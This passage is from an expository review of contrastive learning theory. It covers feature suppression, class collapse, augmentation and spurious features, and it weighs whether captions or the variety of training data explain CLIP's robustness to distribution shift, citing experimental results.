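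This evidence consists mainly of pictures of features, plots of clusters and counts of active neurons. It shows that augmentation changes what a network learns in the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't measure how much that improves accuracy. Wen and Li also found that supervised networks had more colourful features than contrastive ones, but only the contrastive networks were trained with colour changes, so the augmentation may explain the difference.

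### Irrelevant features that survive augmentation

Removing sample noise doesn't guarantee the encoder learns the feature we want. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied data in which augmentation redraws the noise but leaves several recurring features intact. In their example, each image has a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not) and one irrelevant feature, such as a background of grass or forest.

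The encoder is linear and has p outputs. There are K features in total, and K − 2 of them are irrelevant. Feature k has strength φₖ. Because each image contains only one irrelevant feature, the average variance of an irrelevant feature is φₖ²/(K − 2). Among the encoders that reach the lowest possible loss, Xue and colleagues consider the one with the smallest weights. They prove that it keeps the p largest items from this list and discards the rest:

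1, φ₁², φ₂², φ₃²/(K − 2), …, φ_K²/(K − 2)

The first item belongs to the constant part of the output, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the strengths of the class and subclass features. Suppose K = 4, p = 4, φ₁ = 0.8, φ₂ = 1 and both irrelevant features have strength 1.2. The list is then 1, 0.64, 1, 0.72, 0.72. The encoder can keep only four items, so it discards the class feature, which has the smallest value, 0.64. If the irrelevant features had strength 1.1, their variances would be 0.605, and the encoder would keep the class feature and discard one of the irrelevant features.

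*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which uses leukaemia diagnosis as its case study, defines **feature suppression** as an encoder's output failing to capture at least one feature in a chosen target set. The definition has to specify a target because the contrastive loss doesn't contain one.

Xue and colleagues attribute suppression to simplicity bias, but they use "simple" differently from Shah and colleagues, whose simple features were those that needed few linear pieces. Here, every feature is linear, and the simple ones are those that vary most between images. Other encoders with equally low loss do learn the class feature, but Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent is biased towards the encoder with small weights, which suppresses the class feature. Their linear simulations support this, since the class feature faded once an irrelevant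 feature had a larger variance.

A larger output can solve this problem by making room for all the features. A second theorem describes a case where a larger output doesn't help. There are so many irrelevant features that almost every image has its own, which identifies the image just as sample noise does. When the augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature and leaves the irrelevant one untouched, the smallest-weight encoder ignores the class feature, however many outputs it has.

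### Random bits and wider networks

To test suppression, Xue and colleagues added an extra channel of random bits to each image, with the same bits in both copies. More bits make an image easier to identify. Among 256 images, two random bits leave about 64 candidates, whereas 15 bits almost always leave only one.

On MNIST, more bits made digit recognition worse, and a larger output helped except with 15 bits. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, accuracy on 20 broad classes rose from 23.5% with a network width parameter of 4 to 52.3% with 64 and 57.4% with 128. A wider network also has more capacity, so reduced suppression may not explain the whole gain.

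According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio encoders, earlier experiments showed that a few bits of easily learned information can completely prevent a model from learning competing features. One explanation concerns the part of the loss that spreads different images evenly over the space of possible outputs. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) argues that an encoder can achieve this spread by using one suitable feature and ignoring others.

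### Labels can create a different blind spot

Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to define the matched pairs. Any two images of the same class form a pair, so a fluffy dog can be paired with a smooth-haired one. Fluffiness then differs within pairs, and the encoder can match them by ignoring it. Xue and colleagues prove that, among the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights puts no weight on a subclass feature like fluffiness when that feature averages zero. This loss of subclass information is called **class collapse**. Other encoders with the same loss keep the subclass feature, so class collapse, like suppression, is not inevitable.

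They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using only the 20 broad classes to form pairs. Its accuracy on the 100 narrower classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, which shows that the network had learned the finer distinctions and later lost them. Its accuracy on the broad classes did not fall.

A weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses can avoid both failures. Xue and colleagues prove this for the linear encoder and tested it on CIFAR-100 with one random bit:

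| Training loss | Accuracy on 20 broad classes | Accuracy on 100 narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Weighted sum | 63.9% | 35.7% |

The weighted sum beat the best single loss on both measures, but only slightly. The gains were larger where there was only one failure to correct. On CIFAR-100 without random bits, accuracy on the narrow classes was 41.4% with the weighted sum, compared with 26.1% with the supervised loss. On MNIST with random bits, accuracy was 79.4% with the weighted sum, compared with 61.2% with the unsupervised loss.

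### Mostly spurious features in graphs

Training without labels can affect how a model performs out of distribution if the features it retains are spurious. Yao, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024), using graphs, which are networks of nodes such as the atoms in a molecule. Each graph has an invariant part that determines its label and a spurious part. In a molecule, a small group of atoms may determine a biochemical property, while the much larger scaffold is only correlated with it.

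The method trains on unaugmented graphs with the infomax objective, which makes the representation of the whole graph as informative as possible about each of its nodes. Larger parts of the graph contain more nodes, so they have more influence on this objective.

Suppose each node's representation carries more information about its own part of the graph than about the other, and the difference is between δₗ and δᵣ. Switching one slot in the graph representation from encoding the invariant part to encoding the spurious part gains at least δₗ for every spurious node and loses at most δᵣ for every invariant node. If the spurious part has 20 nodes and the invariant part has 5, the switch is a net gain whenever δᵣ is less than four times δₗ. Yao and colleagues prove that the optimal representation then contains only spurious features. Their condition doesn't depend on how strongly the spurious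 features correlate with the label, because the objective never uses the label.

They tested this on artificial graphs with three classes. Much as in Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, they trained a small new classifier on data in which the spurious correlation no longer held. With the infomax encoder, test accuracy was below 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. With an encoder from ordinary supervised training, accuracy matched or exceeded that of many specialised methods. The supervised encoder had therefore learned invariant features that the label-free encoder largely lacked, or at least that the new classifier couldn't extract from it.

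Yao and colleagues exploited this weakness by using the label-free encoder to find spurious features, then training a new network to avoid relying on them. On the artificial graphs with the strongest correlation, the new network reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training. The gains on real molecules were smaller.

Which features contrastive learning favours depends on what the training matches. An augmentation that altered the scaffold while preserving the important group of atoms could favour the invariant part, so the experiment doesn't show that every contrastive method favours spurious features.

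### Why more data doesn't replace good augmentation

Wen and Li asked why contrastive learning needs stronger augmentation than supervised learning. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) answer this exactly for linear models in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. Their loss trains the model to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an input. It prevents collapse by requiring the outputs to vary equally in all directions, instead of using unmatched pairs.

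With unlimited data, the encoder ranks each direction of the input by a ratio:

variance shared by the two copies / total variance after augmentation

The encoder keeps the directions with the highest ratios of original variance to total variance after augmentation. Suppose a signal direction has a variance of 4 and a noise direction a variance of 100, and the augmentation adds random variation with a variance of 1 to both. The ratio is 4/5 = 0.80 for the signal and 100/101 = 0.99 for the noise, so the encoder keeps the noise direction over the signal direction. If the augmentation also adds fresh noise with a variance of 100 along the noise direction, the ratio there falls to 100/201 = 0.50, and the encoder keeps the signal direction instead.

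These ratios don't depend on the number of examples, so more data improves the estimates of them but can't change their order. A supervised linear model with enough examples learns to ignore the noise under any fixed augmentation, because the noise varies among examples with the same label. Without labels, contrastive learning relies on augmentation to determine what counts as noise, and augmentation helps only if it disturbs the noise proportionally more than the signal.

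Van Assel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by applying one fixed corruption to each image, such as fog or blur. With the same augmentations, SimCLR lost much more accuracy than supervised training as the corruption became stronger. They then added a mild, random version of the same corruption to the augmentations. For fog at strength 4 out of 5, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%.

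Across 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, the extra augmentation helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. It generally didn't help with changes in brightness or with spatter, which covers parts of the image. Van Assel and colleagues point out that their theory assumes noise and signal occupy separate directions, but spatter can hide the object.

Standard augmentations involve a similar trade-off. Random colour changes keep a network from matching crops by colour, but they also train it to ignore colour even when it is useful. Whoever chooses an augmentation therefore has to know beforehand which differences matter.

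### When augmentation teaches little invariance

Contrastive features can be useful for reasons other than ignoring what the augmentation disturbs. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) study small convolutional networks that average their responses over all positions in an image. They prove that, for several simple augmentations, the best such network performs **partial whitening**. It measures how strongly an image varies at certain spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, and rescales these measurements so that each varies equally across the dataset.

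The trained networks learned wave-shaped filters, as predicted, even when the two copies were identical. This seems to conflict with Wen and Li's finding that features are useless without augmentation, but these networks average over positions, which discards much of the detail that would identify an individual image. In Wen and Li's model, augmentation has to remove that detail.

With most augmentations, contrastive training gave about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a simple whitening method that involves no contrastive training and is not invariant to most of the alterations. The exception was a stronger, standard combination of flips, crops of varying size and shape, and non-linear colour changes, which produced more localised filters that captured more than partial whitening. The networks were small and their accuracy was far below the state of the art, but the results suggest that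 a gain from contrastive training is not by itself evidence that augmentation has taught the network to ignore noise.

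## Do captions explain the robustness of CLIP and similar image-text models?

Contrastive learning can also match images with captions instead of with altered copies of themselves. Huang and colleagues prove for the patch model that a second kind of data with a clearer signal can keep a network from memorising noise, so captions might help a network learn the signal in images. CLIP's robustness seems to fit this account, since CLIP learned from captioned web images. But its 400 million training images are also far more varied than ImageNet's, and that variety might explain its robustness just as well as the captions do.

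CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called **zero-shot** classification. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, it encodes each class name as text and picks the class whose text is most similar to the image.

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet usually do better on shifted data too, so researchers compare models with equal ImageNet accuracy. They fit a curve to the results of ordinary ImageNet models to predict accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's **effective robustness** is how far its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds that prediction.

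### How captions could weaken a shortcut

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, developed a theory for this question. Their encoders are linear, and they use a simplified contrastive loss without the logarithm. After training, the similarity between an image with features z and a caption with features z′ is approximately

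Σ Cᵢⱼ · zᵢ · z′ⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the average product of image feature i and caption feature j over the matched training pairs.

Suppose most photographs of cows show grass. Cows vary a lot in appearance, while grass looks much the same everywhere. In the model, the core feature has mean y, the label, and standard deviation 1. The spurious feature almost always agrees with y in training and hardly varies. A classifier trained with supervision relies on the spurious feature because it varies less, so its accuracy is at most one third on images where that feature disagrees with y.

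Each photograph has its own caption, so a contrastively trained model also has to tell one cow from another, which rewards features that differ between cows. The formula adds the core feature's variance to its weight, which becomes 1 + 1 = 2, while the spurious feature's weight is about 1. When the grass is misleading, the total evidence averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right 69% of the time. If the grass is misleading half the time, accuracy is at least 81%, and no model can exceed 85%.

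This works only if the captions describe the cows. If they use only the word "cow", the core weight falls to 1 and accuracy on the misleading images falls to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference.

A second mechanism uses information from other classes. Most photographs of trees show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. If the caption mentions the tree, the model can learn that trees needn't be green, whereas a supervised network is trained only with the label "wolf".

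This mechanism needs many classes. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, each class has a spurious feature ten times as strong as its core feature, and both appear independently in other classes at a third of their usual strength. Supervised training reaches at most 60% accuracy once the spurious correlation disappears. By their formula, contrastive training reaches 100% if there are more than about 3,600 classes and the captions mention every feature. With 10,000 classes, its accuracy is at most 50% unless captions mention each incidental feature at least 36% of the time.

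*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that CLIP can fail, using almost the same model as the cow example. The spurious feature is stronger than the core feature, as when grass fills most of the picture. With a core standard deviation of 1, the theorem applies when the spurious feature is at least 1.5 times as strong as the core feature. CLIP is then wrong at least about half the time when the spurious feature misleads.

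The similarity formula explains the change because the background's strength enters it twice, once through the image and once through C. The background's contribution therefore grows with the square of its strength. At 1.5 times the strength, it contributes 2.25, compared with 2 for the core feature. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and which one describes CLIP depends on the data.

Xue and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, using vectors as captions. Contrastive training was more robust than supervised training if the captions specified which digit was shown, and detail about the colour had little effect. They also trained small networks on two sets of captioned photographs. Effective robustness fell when they replaced the captions with labels, or when they stopped contrasting images with captions from the same class. But in the first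 of these experiments, they trained only three layers on top of frozen, pre-trained encoders. The contrastive models were also less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ones, so their accuracy on shifted data was only comparable to that of the supervised models.

### When captions leave things out

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, asked why zero-shot classification works when captions omit much of the image. In their model, an image and its caption share one feature, such as a stop sign. Each also has features of its own, such as clouds that the caption doesn't mention. Once the shared feature is known, the image's own features are independent of the caption's.

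They prove that if the contrastive loss is close enough to its best value, the zero-shot error is small. The bound contains the term

2B · exp(−γ/τ)

where B is the number of pairs in a batch, γ is the gap in similarity between right and wrong matches, and τ is the temperature. With γ = 0.1, τ = 0.01 and 64 pairs, this is about 0.006. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs it is about 3, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the gap is wider.

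The contrastive loss has an advantage over predicting the caption's representation with a squared loss. The best prediction under squared loss includes the average of the caption's own features, so an accidental detail in the class description can change which class the model predicts. Chen, Deng and colleagues give an example with K classes in which the resulting error is at least 1/(3K), a weak bound that is about 0.03% for 1,000 classes.

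In their experiment, the encoders probably failed in a different way from the one their theory describes, by collapsing to nearly the same output for every input. Training only to bring matched pairs together gave 10% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, compared with 64% for the contrastive loss. Their theory implies that a squared loss preserves the shared feature well enough for a labelled classifier to use, but such a classifier reached only 14% in the experiment.

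The guarantee extends to shifted data only if the χ² distance, a measure of the shift, is bounded. This distance is infinite if the test data include anything that had zero probability in training. The guarantee therefore does not cover entirely new kinds of image, which Aaronson and colleagues' overlap condition also excludes.

### The same images with and without captions

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of captions from that of images in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one set of networks on the images and text with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with class labels. On most shifted test sets, both sets of networks followed the same curve, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained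 text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They then used 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Their alternative trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR. It then fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose titles or descriptions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class:

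| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Effective robustness was similar, so a network can get most of this benefit without a language model. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions and several contrastive losses, and none explained CLIP's robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude by elimination that the variety of the training images is the main cause.

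Xue and colleagues dispute that the images are the only cause. The two papers may be describing different kinds of captions. Flickr titles such as "Reflected Duck" often name the object without saying how it differs from others of its kind, so they provide little of the detail that the mechanism in the cow example needs. More detailed captions could still help, but CLIP's own captions also came from the web and may often lack that detail too.

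Other evidence suggests that CLIP's training method isn't enough by itself to make a model robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that robust CLIP models have a few features with activations far above the average. Non-robust models trained the same way lacked these features.

### Removing images that resemble the test

If the images matter most, CLIP may do well because it has seen pictures like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They retrained CLIP on about 200 million web images plus ImageNet, after removing every training image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet image did.

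For the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet model of similar accuracy would score only about 14%. Accuracy on paintings and other renditions fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of the advantage.

The filter removed a drawing of a dog if it was too close to a test drawing, but left many drawings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* found that training CLIP only on natural photographs hurt its accuracy on renditions, so CLIP seems to benefit from having seen the same style, even if it doesn't need near-copies of the test images. This weakens the case that it learned features that carry over to new styles.

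### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The standard shifted test sets also favour CLIP because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They collected wildlife photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed between backgrounds by more than five percentage points. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

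Other CLIP models had the same weakness, including these:

| Network | Training data | Common backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, loosely filtered web data | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, strictly filtered web data | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
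| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

The second and third rows give the most informative comparison, because the two models have the same architecture and the same accuracy on common backgrounds. The CLIP model loses more accuracy when the background changes, so captions and varied data evidently don't protect against every shortcut.

The comparison is biased against CLIP, however, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which photographs went into the test. Some of the photographs may also be hard for reasons other than the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and cropped each image to the animal. For a large CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 points to between 8.5 and 13.1, depending on how they located and cut out the animal. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition,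 Robustly* (2024), isolating the animal narrowed a smaller CLIP model's gap from 15.5 points to only 13.2. The background therefore seems to cause less than half of the drop, and the rest may come from harder photographs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether captions help against an artificial shortcut. They fine-tuned CLIP on images in which 80% of each class had a particular background colour. Captions that named the object, or both the object and the colour, made CLIP no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. This fits Xue and colleagues' theory too, since neither kind of caption describes how objects of the same class differ.

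### Tests of newer models

The broadest recent test covers 194 public image-text models from 16 families. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two tests of shortcuts. CelebA has one shortcut, gender. UrbanCars has two, because it shows city and country cars with a misleading background, a misleading second object such as a cow, or both. These are the rank correlations with the size of the model and of its training set:

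| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In comparisons that changed only the size of the image network, larger models scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context indicates the correct answer.

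On CounterAnimal, by contrast, larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy, while more training data alone did not reliably help. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models resisted spurious cues better, and that CLIP resisted them better than linear classifiers did. The effect of scale therefore depends on the shortcut, so results from a single benchmark are not enough to establish it.

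Data quality looks more promising, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Sarridis and colleagues report average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars of 78.7% for models trained on a curated set of about two billion examples, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, but the averages cover different architectures, and the curated set also includes "dataset reinforcement", which goes beyond filtering. Their table allows a closer comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered set of about one billion examples from the same project. Models trained on either set average 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered set average 81.1%, against 52.7% for the unfiltered set.

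None of these models has more than 3.6 billion parameters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 larger models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best often relied on the 124 spurious patterns in the test. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen, but somewhat reduced overall performance. Training against deliberate attacks is not a general remedy either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a version of CLIP trained this way did worse than ordinary CLIP on most tests of natural variation.

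### Which predictions researchers have tested at scale

Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that CLIP loses robustness when a classifier trained on labels replaces its text descriptions. This holds for full-size models. When *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) used ImageNet to train a linear classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, effective robustness dropped significantly. But the classifier learned from ImageNet's narrower range of images as well as from its labels, so we can't tell from this test which caused the loss.

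The prediction about detailed captions has less support. When Fang and colleagues replaced the Flickr text with a short template containing only the class name, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, but effective robustness did not change. A proper test would keep millions of images fixed and vary how fully the captions describe the main object and its surroundings. Xue and colleagues varied the captions this way only with handwritten digits, and their experiment on contrasting images within a class was also small.

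Huang and colleagues' explanation, that a cleaner second modality keeps a network from memorising noise, is even harder to test on CLIP. Nobody can measure the signal and noise coefficients of a model trained on web images, because nobody knows which part of a photograph is signal (μ) and which is noise (ξ). The benefits of filtering are consistent with the theory, since captions that match their images better carry more signal. But filtering also changes which images the model is trained on, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters more than the better captions.
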